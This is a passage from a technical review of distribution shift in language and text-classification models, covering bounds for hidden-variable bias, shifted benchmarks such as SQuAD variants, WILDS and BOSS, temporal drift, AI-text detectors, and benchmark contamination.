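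It can fail when the annotators change. Suppose that the source and target contain the same mix of texts, but two panels supply the labels. The classifier disagrees with 10% of panel A's labels and 30% of panel B's. Panel A supplies 80% of the labels in the source and 20% in the target, so the true loss rises from 0.14 to 0.26, as it did with the reviews. But the mix of texts is the same, so every weight computed from the texts is 1. If the texts also don't help predict which labels the classifier will get wrong, the best outcome model predicts a loss of 0.14 for every text. The short estimate is therefore 0.14. Being doubly robust doesn't help, because neither the weights nor the outcome model takes the panel into account.

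### A limit on the error

The difference between the short and long values is called omitted variable bias. Lin and colleagues limit it with an inequality that they adapt from *Long Story Short* (2021), by Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues, which studies the same problem in estimates of cause and effect:

|L_short − L_DR| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The table explains each symbol and gives its value in the example with two panels.

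| Symbol | Meaning | Two panels |
|---|---|---|
| σ | The typical error when the outcome model predicts the loss from the representation | 0.347 |
| ν | The typical size of the weights computed from the representation, which is 1 if the two collections look identical | 1 |
| C_Y | How much of the outcome model's remaining error the hidden variables would explain | 0.231 |
| C_D | How much the hidden variables would add to the variation in the weights | 1.5 |
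| ρ | How closely the hidden variables' effect on the loss matches their effect on the weights | 1 |

"Typical" here means the square root of the average square. C_Y² is the share of σ² that the hidden variables explain, and C_D² is the proportional increase in the average squared weight when the weights include those variables. In the example, the average squared weight rises from 1 to 0.8 × (1/4)² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25, so C_D² is 2.25. The product of all five values is 0.12, which equals the difference between the short estimate of 0.14 and the true loss of 0.26.

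ρ is needed because a hidden variable biases the estimate only if it both affects the loss and differs between the collections. If the two panels supplied the same shares of labels in both, the short estimate would be right even though the panels disagree. (The paper defines ρ as a squared correlation, but the inequality holds in general only with the size of the correlation itself.)

A developer can estimate σ and ν from the available data, but not the other three values. Suppose that σ = 0.4, ν² = 1.2 and the developer assumes that ρ · C_Y · C_D = 0.5. The limit is then

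0.5 × 0.4 × √1.2 ≈ 0.22,

so a model with an estimated loss of 0.30 could really have a loss of 0.52, or one as low as 0.08.

The inequality restricts how far L_DR, the long loss, can be from the short estimate, so the usable worst case is the short estimate plus the limit, as in this calculation. The paper's formula instead adds the limit to L_DR, which the developer doesn't know.

The method also depends on overlap, which is harder to satisfy when it must cover outside facts as well as texts. If panel B had labelled nothing in the source, its labels would have infinite weight, and the limit would be infinite. New datasets often lack this overlap because they have entirely new annotators and guidelines. The method could still apply if the new annotators judge like some of the old ones, but nobody can check that from the texts.

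A small ν may mean that the collections are similar, but it may also mean that the representation doesn't capture the difference between them. In the two-panel example, the loss nearly doubles even though ν is 1, its lowest possible value.

### Mathematics problems with a small change

Lin and colleagues tested the method on problems from MATH, a collection of American high-school competition questions, and on altered versions from *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Huang and colleagues recruited 12 doctoral students to alter 279 of the hardest problems in two ways, with as few edits as possible. Both alterations change the answer. The original solution method still works for the simple version, but the hard version needs a different, more advanced one.

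For example, in one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random. The probability that the three are sitting together is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in order, and the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the hard version correctly in half of 20 attempts, and some of its wrong answers treated the new condition as if it were the old one.

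| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The scores are out of date, but the problems are still useful because the important change is in the text yet easy to miss. When Huang and colleagues used embeddings to match each altered problem with its original, the original was almost always the closest match, for the hard versions as well as the simple ones. A distance based on those embeddings would therefore hardly distinguish an edit that preserves the solution method from one that invalidates it.

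However, unfamiliarity explains only part of the fall in accuracy on the hard problems. The students deliberately made these problems harder, so even a person who had never seen the originals would probably do worse on them. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. The rest had other causes, such as mistakes in algebra.

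Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with MATH as the source and each altered set as a target. They computed the weights and outcome models from several representations, including word lists, small language models such as BERT, and GPT-4.1 itself. The standard doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both targets, more so for the hard problems. This matches their warning that ignoring hidden factors makes a model look more capable than it is.

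The worst-case estimate worsened as the assumed hidden variables grew stronger, until it matched GPT-4.1's true performance. This match does not confirm the method by itself, because an optimistic estimate with a growing penalty will eventually reach the true value. The useful result is the strength at which the two match, and finding it requires labels from the target. That strength was much greater for the hard problems than for the simple ones, as one would expect if the representations had lost the logic of the questions.

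On the hard problems, the hidden variables appeared weakest when GPT-4.1 supplied the representation. GPT-4.1 also gave a much larger ν², which suggests that its representation captured the difference between the two sets. Most of the other representations gave values close to 1, so the sets looked nearly identical under them. The larger ν² partly explains why the hidden variables appeared weaker, because their inferred strength is the error in the estimate divided by σν. With σ = 0.4 and an error of 0.2, a ν² of 1 implies a strength of 0.5, but a ν² of 4 implies only 0.25. One word list, Empath, produced a large negative estimate of ν², although an average of squares can't be negative. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign of a severe failure of overlap.

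### Training for the worst case

A developer can also train a model to minimise the worst-case loss instead of the estimated loss. Lin and colleagues tried this on three datasets, with simple linear models whose inputs were scores from word lists or similar features. These experiments therefore don't show how well the method would work for training a large language model.

With Amazon reviews, they created the hidden variables themselves, so they knew exactly how strong these were. They trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of office products, using an artificial label computed from ten known features of the text. In each of 100 runs, they withheld some of those features from the model. The stronger the hidden variables were, the more worst-case training improved on the standard doubly robust method. This confirms that worst-case training can work when a developer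 knows how strong the hidden variables are.

The other two datasets had real labels, and the strength of their shifts was unknown. EmoBank contains sentences that annotators rated from negative to positive. The hidden variable was the writer's intention. Lin and colleagues trained on sentences whose writers intended a positive tone and tested on sentences whose writers intended a more negative one. For the hate speech dataset, they trained on comments from Reddit and tested on comments from the social network Gab.

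On both datasets, accuracy on the target rose as the assumed strength increased, then fell. It was highest at a strength of about 0.8 for EmoBank and 0.06 for hate speech. Lin and colleagues conclude that hidden variables are strong in EmoBank and weak in the move from Reddit to Gab. They note that the Reddit comments came from communities whose users were expected to resemble Gab's, so there may have been little shift.

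The weak result for hate speech is consistent with the large differences between annotators that Röttger and colleagues and Sap and colleagues found. Annotators can disagree strongly without causing a shift if the same mix of annotators labels both collections. The Reddit and Gab comments belong to one dataset, and similar annotators probably labeled them with similar instructions. A test that used Reddit labels from one research group and Gab labels from another might give a very different result.

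The contrast between 0.8 and 0.06 is also hard to interpret because the two experiments used different representations. The EmoBank experiment used one from a plain word list, while the hate speech experiment used one that included more context and so may have lost less of the text. EmoBank also has a problem with overlap. If the source contains only positive intentions and the target only negative ones, no target intention could have occurred in the source, so the inequality gives no finite limit. The theory therefore doesn't explain why the penalty still improved the model.

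### Choosing the strengths

A developer has to choose ρ, C_Y and C_D because they cannot be read from the data without target labels. Lin and colleagues suggest using a more detailed representation as a stand-in for the long model and measuring how much the simpler one omits. If no more detailed representation is available, the developer can remove known features from the existing one and measure the effect. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) had already used similar measures of fidelity and overlap to study the effects of particular wording.

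A more detailed representation can reveal content that a simpler one lost, but it is still computed from the text, so it doesn't directly measure facts outside the text, such as a change of annotators. Developers can remove known features to see how much each one matters, then use those results as a reference for how much a hidden variable may matter. They still have to judge whether the comparison is plausible.

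In both real datasets, setting the strengths too high reduced the benefit of worst-case training. A developer with a few hundred target labels could check the chosen strengths, but could also use those labels to estimate accuracy directly. The method is therefore most useful when no target labels are available, which is also when the strengths are hardest to choose.

### Do tables have the same problem?

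Hidden variables clearly cause problems for tables, as when a model was moved from California to Puerto Rico and the data had no column for English proficiency. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) reports that hidden variables affecting both the columns and the label are common in real tabular benchmarks. If the distribution of such a variable changes, p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) can all change at once, even though the joint distribution of inputs and labels stays the same for each value of the variable. This would help explain why real shifts are so often mixtures of different types.

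Reddy and colleagues also show that adding columns can help if they carry information about the hidden variable. In one artificial example, the outcome rises with an input within every group, but a model trained on all the groups together predicts that it falls. Adding a column related to the hidden variable improved predictions for new groups. This could explain why, in an earlier study of 16 real tables, models that used every available column did better than those restricted to likely causes of the outcome.

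A text may contain clues about its writer that a table would leave out, such as fluency in English, but it contains none about the annotators who label it. Tables often don't have this problem because their labels are usually recorded outcomes, though a diagnosis or a credit grade also depends on who assigned it and under which rules.

Tables also lose information at an earlier stage than text does. People leave out much of it when they decide which columns to record, and a later model can't recover, for example, what a doctor saw but never entered. Text usually loses information when a model computes its representation, so a developer who still has the original texts can process them again with a better model.

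None of these studies separates a model's loss of accuracy on text into the parts caused by covariate shift and concept shift, as Liu and colleagues did for 169 shifts in tables, so the evidence doesn't establish which kind of data hidden variables affect more. The evidence does show that it is unsafe to assume p(y|x) is stable for text when the annotators or their instructions change, or when the answer depends on a time or place that the text omits.

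## What tests of text models under shift have found

In published tests, text models lose anywhere from none to more than half of their accuracy under shift. Much of this range comes from how researchers made the shifted test sets. Some collected new texts using the original procedure, while others took a separate dataset for a similar task and accepted whatever differences came with it.

### New passages for SQuAD

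SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, consists of Wikipedia passages and questions that paid workers wrote about them. The answer to each question is a stretch of the passage, and the usual score, F1, measures how much a model's answer overlaps with the workers' answers. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) made new test sets for SQuAD, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. The four sets had about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, with passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the original passage lengths and used nearly the same instructions, online form and pay, so the main change was the source of the passages.

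They then ran more than 100 models that other researchers had submitted to SQuAD's public ranking. For comparison, they also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 SQuAD questions. In the table, the slope is the number of points a model gained on the new set for each extra point on the original, and R² measures how well a straight line fits the results.

| Source of passages | Models' average drop in F1 | People's drop in F1 | Slope | R² |
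|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The small drop on new Wikipedia passages suggests that the models had not overfitted to the original test during four years of competition. Scores dropped much more on Reddit and Amazon, though better models lost less. BiDAF, an early network, scored 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on Amazon, while BERT scored 92.7 and 80.8.

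People answered questions about Amazon reviews almost as well as questions about new Wikipedia passages, even though they had practised only on SQuAD. So the Amazon questions can't be much harder for a careful reader, and the workers who wrote the answers can't have followed very different conventions. Most of the models' 17-point drop must therefore come from the models themselves.

The cause of the drop is less clear. About 19% of the Amazon questions and 20% of the Reddit ones required world knowledge to match the wording of question and passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD. But when Miller and colleagues reweighted the models' SQuAD scores to match the new mix of reasoning types, the reweighted scores predicted virtually none of the drop. Reweighting by answer type or sentence structure predicted only a little of it. Extra training data did not reliably help either. The best of the models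 trained on six question-answering datasets beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon, but many of the others were hardly more robust than when trained on SQuAD alone.

### Pretraining and model size

The models in the SQuAD ranking ranged from networks with little pretraining to BERT and its successors. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied this difference in pretraining directly in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, comparing 13 models on seven datasets. For instance, they divided restaurant reviews by cuisine and paired critics' short reviews of films with amateurs' long ones.

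Pretrained models usually lost much less than older networks. When sentences came from a new source, an LSTM, an older type of network, lost over 35% of its score for judging how similar two sentences are, while RoBERTa's score rose slightly. On natural language inference, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, a BERT model trained on telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. These results date from 2020, so some shifts in text had stopped being a serious problem by then.

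The amount of pretraining text can't be the whole explanation. Some of the weaker models used GloVe word embeddings, which were trained on about 840 billion tokens, while BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the text and the training objective may also matter.

They also found that larger versions of BERT and a related model did not have smaller gaps, unlike larger image models. By contrast, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, tested 21 models on more than 14,000 domain shifts and found that larger fine-tuned models lost less performance, especially in classification. The later study covers far more tasks and shifts, so its result is probably the better guide. Calderon, Porat and colleagues also found that more fine-tuning data raised accuracy both in and out of distribution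 but could slightly widen the gap between them, because the model fitted its source domain more closely.

### Reviews by new people and comments about particular groups

WILDS, the collection by Koh and colleagues, includes two text tasks that are scored on more than average accuracy. In the first, a model predicts the star ratings of Amazon reviews by people who are not in the training data. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) describes a version with 5,008 reviewers for training and 1,334 others, with about 75 reviews each, for the final test. The main measure is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so the model does worse for a tenth of the reviewers.

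The original baseline, a small relative of BERT, was right on about 72% of the test reviews but only about 54% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Some of this difference is chance. Even if the model were equally good for everyone, with 75 reviews per person the 10th percentile would still be about 65%. The rest may partly reflect how people give stars, since two customers can both write "works fine" but give five stars and three. If the reviewer is new, a model can't tell from the text alone which rating they gave.

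The second task is to recognise toxic comments, with 269,038 comments for training and 133,782 for testing. Comments are grouped by the demographic group they mention, and the usual measure is accuracy on the worst-scoring group. In Singh and Ortega (2022), *Addressing Distribution Shift at Test Time in Pre-trained Language Models*, the baseline scores 92.3% on average and 53.7% on the worst group. Every group is present in training, which makes this a subpopulation shift. The low score therefore shows a weakness on certain comments that is not visible in the average, rather than a failure on unfamiliar ones.

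Singh and Ortega adapted the model during testing, without labels. For each comment, their program generates 20 variants by paraphrasing or replacing words with synonyms, discards those that change the prediction too much, and adjusts the model to be more certain about the rest. This raised average accuracy by 2.9 points and worst-group accuracy by 1.6, so the gap between the two widened by 1.3 points.

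### Text from later years

New names and events also appear in text after a language model's training ends. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect with pairs of models that had the same design and the same amount of training text. One model in each pair was trained on text up to September 2017, and the other's training text included documents from 2018 and 2019. Both then predicted unseen documents from those two years. The comparison was necessary because perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, also varies with the length of each month's documents.

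The outdated model's perplexity was 6% higher on one news collection, 8% on scientific abstracts and 16% on a larger news collection. The differences were larger for later test documents. They also depend on how much recent text the other model was trained on, which was 35% of its training data for the larger news collection and 6% for the smaller one.

Predictions worsened fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. Lazaridou and colleagues examined 287 words that had become much more common, such as "Novichok". The outdated model's perplexity was 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. It was 695 where such a word first appeared in a document but only 76 at its second appearance, if the first was still in the model's context and could be copied. A larger model's predictions worsened just as quickly, and a model trained on newer data could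 beat one that was 60% larger but out of date.

Predicting every word is a severe test because each new name counts against the model, but classifiers may not need those names. Chang and colleagues' sentiment classifiers, for example, lost very little accuracy on Amazon reviews from later years. In 2021, Oshin Agarwal and Ani Nenkova studied several tasks whose correct answers don't change with time. They found that old models did not always get worse, but training on more recent data helped in every case. Both can be true because a model trained on 2015 data may score the same on text from 2019 as on text from 2016, while a model trained on 2018 data scores higher on the 2019 text.

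Performance falls more over time on other classification tasks. Kelvin Luu and colleagues found in the same period that the loss varied greatly among eight tasks, and that further pretraining on recent unlabelled text was a poor substitute for recent labelled examples. Wild-Time, a benchmark from 2022, has five datasets, two of which are text and involve sorting news headlines and research papers by category. Performance fell by about 20% on average across all five, and none of the 13 methods tested solved the problem.

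### BOSS

By 2023 some researchers thought the usual tests were too easy. *GLUE-X* (2022) had extended GLUE, a popular set of language tasks, with other datasets for the same tasks. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected that the GLUE-X datasets had been chosen mainly for their popularity. They also criticised the common pairing of SST and IMDb, because both contain film reviews and their average embeddings are very similar. They built a harder benchmark, BOSS, with five tasks and twenty datasets.

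For each task they chose one large and varied dataset for training and three others for testing. The test sets had to come from different sources and have low semantic similarity to the training set. From each source, they preferred the candidate on which a model trained on the first dataset lost the most accuracy.

For the sentiment part of their benchmark, BOSS, Yuan and colleagues trained T5-large on Amazon reviews, where it scored 90.9%. As shifted test sets they chose DynaSent (47.4%), SemEval (49.9%) and SST (75.2%), on which it averaged 57.5%. They left out Yelp (89.3%), IMDb (92.7%) and another set of product reviews (95.6%), on which it averaged 92.5%. IMDb and the other product reviews are easier because they have no neutral class. BOSS is therefore useful for comparing models on difficult shifts, but its average drop doesn't show how much a typical shift lowers scores.

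Semantic similarity was a poor predictor of difficulty. Of the three chosen sets, DynaSent had the average embedding most similar to Amazon's, yet accuracy fell the most on it.

The table lists all twenty datasets, with the training set for each task first. "Fine-tuned" is a model trained on that training set. "Prompted" is text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, with a few labelled examples from the same training set in its prompt. Scores are accuracy for the first three tasks and F1 for the last two.

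| Task | Dataset | Texts | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon | Product reviews | 90.9 | 84.6 |
| | DynaSent | Sentences selected or written to be difficult | 47.4 | 74.9 |
| | SemEval | Tweets | 49.9 | 68.9 |
| | SST | Film reviews | 75.2 | 77.2 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments | Online comments | 88.6 | 78.2 |
| | AdvCivil | Civil Comments altered to fool a model | 50.7 | 66.0 |
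| | Implicit Hate | Tweets | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| | ToxiGen | Text generated by GPT-3 | 65.7 | 77.0 |
| Inference | MNLI | Ten genres | 89.4 | 71.2 |
| | ANLI | Sentences written to fool a model | 36.2 | 50.9 |
| | ContractNLI | Contracts | 37.1 | 55.3 |
| | WANLI | Sentences generated by GPT-3 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Finding names | Few-NERD | Wikipedia | 79.9 | 48.6 |
| | CoNLL | Reuters news | 69.1 | 57.1 |
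| | E-NER | Legal documents | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| | WNUT | Mostly social media | 45.5 | 42.1 |
| Answering questions | SQuAD | Wikipedia | 93.1 | 82.3 |
| | AdversarialQA | Questions written to fool a model | 51.2 | 57.6 |
| | NewsQA | CNN news | 63.8 | 54.8 |
| | SearchQA | Quiz questions with search results | 37.5 | 69.6 |

### A straight line, a bend and a V

Yuan and colleagues also examined how out-of-distribution scores change as in-distribution scores improve. They varied model size, training time, the number of training examples and the number of adjustable parameters, then plotted one score against the other. Nearly all the pairs followed one of three patterns.

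- **Straight line.** For sentiment, finding names and most of the toxicity sets, both scores rose together. The out-of-distribution score rose more slowly, so the gap eventually widened.
- **Bend.** For question answering, the out-of-distribution score rose slowly at first. Beyond a certain point, small gains on SQuAD brought large gains on the other sets.
- **V shape.** For inference, accuracy on the shifted sets mostly fell as accuracy on MNLI began to rise, then recovered.

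AdvCivil fitted none of these. The better a model did on ordinary Civil Comments, the worse it did on the altered ones.

They suggest that models learn shortcuts before they learn the task. An inference model may first learn to associate "not" with contradiction, or shared words with one sentence following from another. These shortcuts raise accuracy on MNLI and lower it on a dataset whose makers removed them. With more training or a larger model, the shortcuts matter less. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, and the V is shallow in the example they highlight, where accuracy on ANLI stayed between about 28% and 38%. Guessing among three classes gives about 33%.

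A single straight line described the results well for ImageNetV2, and Miller and colleagues found the same for the new SQuAD sets. TableShift also reported a linear relation. These tests were more uniform than BOSS. ImageNetV2 and the new SQuAD sets repeated an existing procedure, and TableShift held out part of each table while keeping the same columns and label definition. BOSS combines datasets that different teams built for different purposes, and some were built specifically to make models fail.

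The closest comparison is in question answering, where both studies started from SQuAD. Miller and colleagues found a straight line when workers wrote the same sort of questions about new passages, while the line in BOSS bent when the questions came from adversaries, news readers or a quiz archive. But the models also differed. Miller and colleagues tested finished systems, whereas the BOSS plots include models that had barely begun to learn, and a bend at low scores could easily be missing from a graph of only good models.

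The contrast with tables is also weaker than it looks. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the straight line almost disappeared for some shifts between places, where the relation between inputs and labels had changed. If some of the BOSS datasets follow different labelling rules, one would expect irregular lines in text too.

### Robustness methods and prompted models

Yuan and colleagues tested five methods that are supposed to make models more robust. EDA makes random edits to the training texts. FreeLB trains the model to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its embeddings. Focal loss gives more weight to examples that are hard for the model, and label smoothing discourages overconfidence. The fifth method is an ensemble meant to keep the main model from relying on known shortcuts.

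None of the methods brought a significant overall gain over plain fine-tuning. FreeLB did best, scoring higher than plain fine-tuning on nine of the fifteen shifted sets, but its average improvement was only 0.9 points. Nearly half of that came from a 6-point gain on AdvCivil. EDA raised accuracy on ContractNLI from 37.1% to 46.3% but lowered it on MNLI, the training source, from 89.4% to 65.6%. The ensemble did worse than plain fine-tuning on every dataset it was tested on except SemEval. Ordinary training was also hard to beat on tables and on DomainBed's images.

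Prompting a large model made a bigger difference. Across the five tasks, the fine-tuned models averaged 88.4 on the training source and 53.5 on the shifted sets, while the prompted model, text-davinci-003, averaged 73.0 and 60.9. Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is preferable for familiar data and prompting for shifted data.

The table supports that advice less clearly than the averages do. The prompted model beat the fine-tuned models on nine of the fifteen shifted sets, including all four whose makers had looked for examples that a model would get wrong. The models they used to find those examples were probably much like the fine-tuned ones, which puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage on those four sets. On the other eleven, the prompted model won five times and lost six. A newer OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, beat the fine-tuned models on only seven of the fifteen.

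Examples from the shifted dataset usually worked no better in the prompt than examples from the training source. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that the domain of the examples affects prompted models, but less than the domain of the training data affects fine-tuned ones. A few examples seem to explain the task more than they tie the model to a domain.

Waldis and colleagues dispute the general preference for prompting. On tasks about arguments and opinions, prompting did better when the class proportions changed greatly between domains, but fine-tuning did better when only the topic changed. Fine-tuning teaches a model how common each class is as well as how to recognise it, which helps as long as the proportions stay the same. Waldis and colleagues got good results from moderately sized models by phrasing the task as filling in a missing word, which the models had learned to do during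 pretraining.

### Harder texts and different labels

Many of these tests compare datasets that differ in difficulty or labelling. These comparisons all meet the definition of distribution shift, but a model can score lower on a harder dataset without being fragile.

Calderon and colleagues account for differences in difficulty between domains by adding a second comparison. The source drop is the model's accuracy on its own domain minus its accuracy on the new one, which is the shift gap with its sign reversed. The target drop is the accuracy on the new domain of the same kind of model trained there, minus the original model's accuracy on that domain.

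Suppose that a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on a new one, a source drop of 15. If a model trained on the new domain would score 80, the target drop is only 5, and the other 10 points come from harder texts. If it would score 70, the target drop is −5, and the supposedly fragile model is better than one trained for the purpose. In general,

source drop = target drop + (source in-domain score − target in-domain score).

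To measure both drops, they assembled seven tasks, each with several domains and enough labelled data to train on any domain. The tasks include classification, summarising Reddit posts and writing titles for reviews. Fine-tuned models lost accuracy, and every task had some difficult shifts. But many large source drops came from moving to a harder domain, and in many cases one drop was positive while the other was negative. They conclude that specially constructed test sets exaggerate the problem, which is generally milder under natural shifts.

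Testing every pair of domains in both directions removes the effect of difficulty from the average drop. Suppose a model scores 90 on domain A when trained on A, and 70 on domain B when trained on B. Trained on A, it scores 65 on B, and trained on B, it scores 80 on A. The source drops are 25 and −10, the target drops are 5 and 10, and both average 7.5. Difficulty still affects the average in a benchmark that only tests shifts from an easier dataset to harder ones, as BOSS mostly does.

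The target drop doesn't solve the problem of different labels. Imagine a binary classifier that is right 90% of the time, and a second team that labels the same texts by a rule that reverses one label in five. The old classifier now scores

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%.

If a new classifier can learn the second team's rule equally well, it scores 90%. The source drop and the target drop are then both 16 points, although no text has changed and the old classifier still labels text as it was trained to.

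Some labels in BOSS probably mean different things in different datasets. Its version of E-NER puts all legal entities under "miscellaneous", a rule that a model trained on Few-NERD's Wikipedia sentences is unlikely to learn. In Amazon reviews, "neutral" presumably means a middling star rating, whereas a neutral tweet may express no opinion. A classifier that had learned the first meaning could mislabel many tweets even if it understood them.

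However, different labels can't explain every low score. Text-davinci-003 was given a few labelled Amazon reviews and scored 27 points higher on DynaSent than the fine-tuned model. Unless it had memorised DynaSent, most of the dataset's labels must follow from the sentences and an ordinary understanding of sentiment. The human scores on the new SQuAD sets support the same conclusion, and memorisation isn't a concern there.

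### Large language models since 2025

Pretraining had closed some gaps by 2020, and prompted models had narrowed others by 2023. None of the studies discussed here repeats the SQuAD, WILDS or BOSS tests with models from 2025 or 2026, so they don't show which of the remaining gaps have closed. Kumar and Mishra's 2025 survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models*, still describes evaluation as fragmented, with no unified metrics or benchmarks. It cites work from 2022 for the claim that large language models lose accuracy out of distribution.

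Rerunning the old tests would not settle the matter. Yuan and colleagues warned in 2023 that nobody knew which of their datasets were out of distribution for models trained on huge public collections, and they regarded text published after a model's training as the only confirmed shift. Their datasets have been public for years, so a high score now could reflect memorization as well as robustness.

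Researchers can also test models under shift by writing new test items, as Huang and colleagues did in 2025 for MATH-Perturb. Seegmiller and Preum instead measured shifts in the prompts people send to language models. Both studies found that models performed worse under shift, although some of the new mathematics problems were also harder than the originals.

### Detectors of AI-written text

The most detailed recent test is of programs that distinguish human from machine writing. It also avoids the problem of different labels, because who or what wrote a text is a fact rather than an annotator's judgement.

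*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, from July 2026, shows that a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 model, roughly matches or beats the specialised detectors that accompany several recent benchmarks. It then tests this detector on MAGE, a collection with ten domains and text from 27 language models. The main measure is the share of machine-written texts the detector catches while wrongly flagging at most 1% of human-written ones.

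The detector caught 80.1% of machine-written texts in distribution. On domains left out of training, it caught 58.8% on average, ranging from 27.4% for news summaries to 86.6% for arguments from an online forum. Each domain was left out in turn, so differences in difficulty should largely cancel out. The decline looks much smaller when measured by ROC-AUC, which fell from 0.982 to 0.934.

Even 58.8% is optimistic for practical use, because choosing a threshold that flags 1% of human texts requires human texts from the new domain. Without them, a developer might flag every text that the detector scores as at least 95% likely to be machine-written. In unfamiliar domains, that rule would have flagged 60.4% of the human texts.

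Another benchmark, FAID, tests the effects of unfamiliar subjects and unfamiliar language models separately and together. The detector classifies writing as human, machine or mixed. Its accuracy was 93.7% in distribution and 92.7% on academic texts involving new language models. Accuracy fell to 72.7% on English-language exam essays involving language models seen in training, and to 67.7% on essays involving new ones. After further training on a small set of the essays, the detector reached 91.5%, so nearly all of the 21-point loss came from the shift rather than from the essays being harder.

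Results varied much more when detectors were tested on a different benchmark from the one they were trained on. A detector trained on academic peer reviews caught 99.9% of machine-written reviews but only 3.4% of MAGE's machine-written texts. The detector trained on MAGE caught 3.8% of the machine-written texts in FAID and 89.6% of those in HC3, an early collection of ChatGPT answers. It caught a smaller share on MAGE itself, so HC3 was evidently easier even though it was new to the detector.

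Training on several benchmarks together did not close the gap. Adapting the detector to each new MAGE domain with ten labelled texts per class raised the average catch rate from 58.8% to 62.5%. Combining the original and adapted detectors, with more weight on the original where it was more confident, raised the rate to 69.0%, recovering about half of the drop from 80.1%.

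## Shift in models trained on much of the web

Researchers can easily tell which texts are out of distribution for a classifier trained on one set of reviews. But chatbots go through several rounds of training, and the companies that build them usually keep most of the training data secret, so outsiders can't be sure that any given test is out of distribution for a chatbot.

### Several training sets, one test

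*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers, distinguishes the distributions of pretraining, fine-tuning and test data. Shift can occur between any two of them, and sometimes between more than one pair at once. Suppose a company fine-tunes a pretrained model on its English support emails. An email in French differs from the fine-tuning data but probably resembles some of the pretraining data. An English email about a product launched last week resembles the fine-tuning data, but nothing in the pretraining data mentions the product. The model may fail on both emails. Fine-tuning on some French emails would probably fix the first failure, but fixing the second requires giving the model facts about the product.

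The kind of shift also depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, a model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the text supplies both the inputs and the labels. The review therefore treats a change of text during pretraining as a change in both p(x) and p(y|x). For a sentiment classifier fine-tuned from the same model, the same change of text could be a pure covariate shift.

The test distribution is often unclear too. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, point out that each application has its own distribution of prompts, which is usually undefined. Averaging over a benchmark gives every question the same weight, as if users asked questions in those proportions. When Ailem and colleagues weighted the questions differently, for example by keeping only one from each group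 of questions on which models behaved alike, scores changed by up to 10% and models moved up to five places in the ranking. Those models are old, but the choice of weights matters for any model that is better at some questions than others.

When the training data are secret, researchers often assume a shift. The review gives the example of BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of tests in which several tasks are meant to measure generalisation, although the training data of the tested models were not public. Models that take images have the same problem. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine images and text, estimates with 95% confidence that for at least 90% of open models, the training data overlap with its out-of-distribution set by no more than 5%. It then uses this estimate as evidence about closed models, which is valid only if their developers collect data in much the same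 way as the developers of open models.

### Leaked test items

Leakage means that test items appear in the training data, which violates the condition that a model be tested on examples it has not seen. It is not a distribution shift, because the leaked items may come from exactly the distribution that the test is supposed to represent.

But leakage can look like shift. Suppose that a model solves 60% of the problems it has not seen and all of those it has memorised, and that 40% of a public test has leaked. Its score on the public test is

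0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 60% = 76%.

A model scores 76% on one test and 60% on a new test made in the same way. The 16-point drop looks like the effect of distribution shift, even though both tests have the same distribution.

Some developers publish their corpora, so researchers can search them for leaked benchmark items. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) makes 45.6 terabytes of text searchable for exact matches. It checked 24 widely used benchmarks against three large corpora and found non-trivial overlap for 12 of them.

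Exact matching misses training examples that restate a test problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for these "semantic duplicates" in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. For each test item, they found the training examples with the closest embeddings and had a language model judge whether learning to solve the example would be enough to solve the item. They searched all the data from the later training stages but only 1% of the pretraining data.

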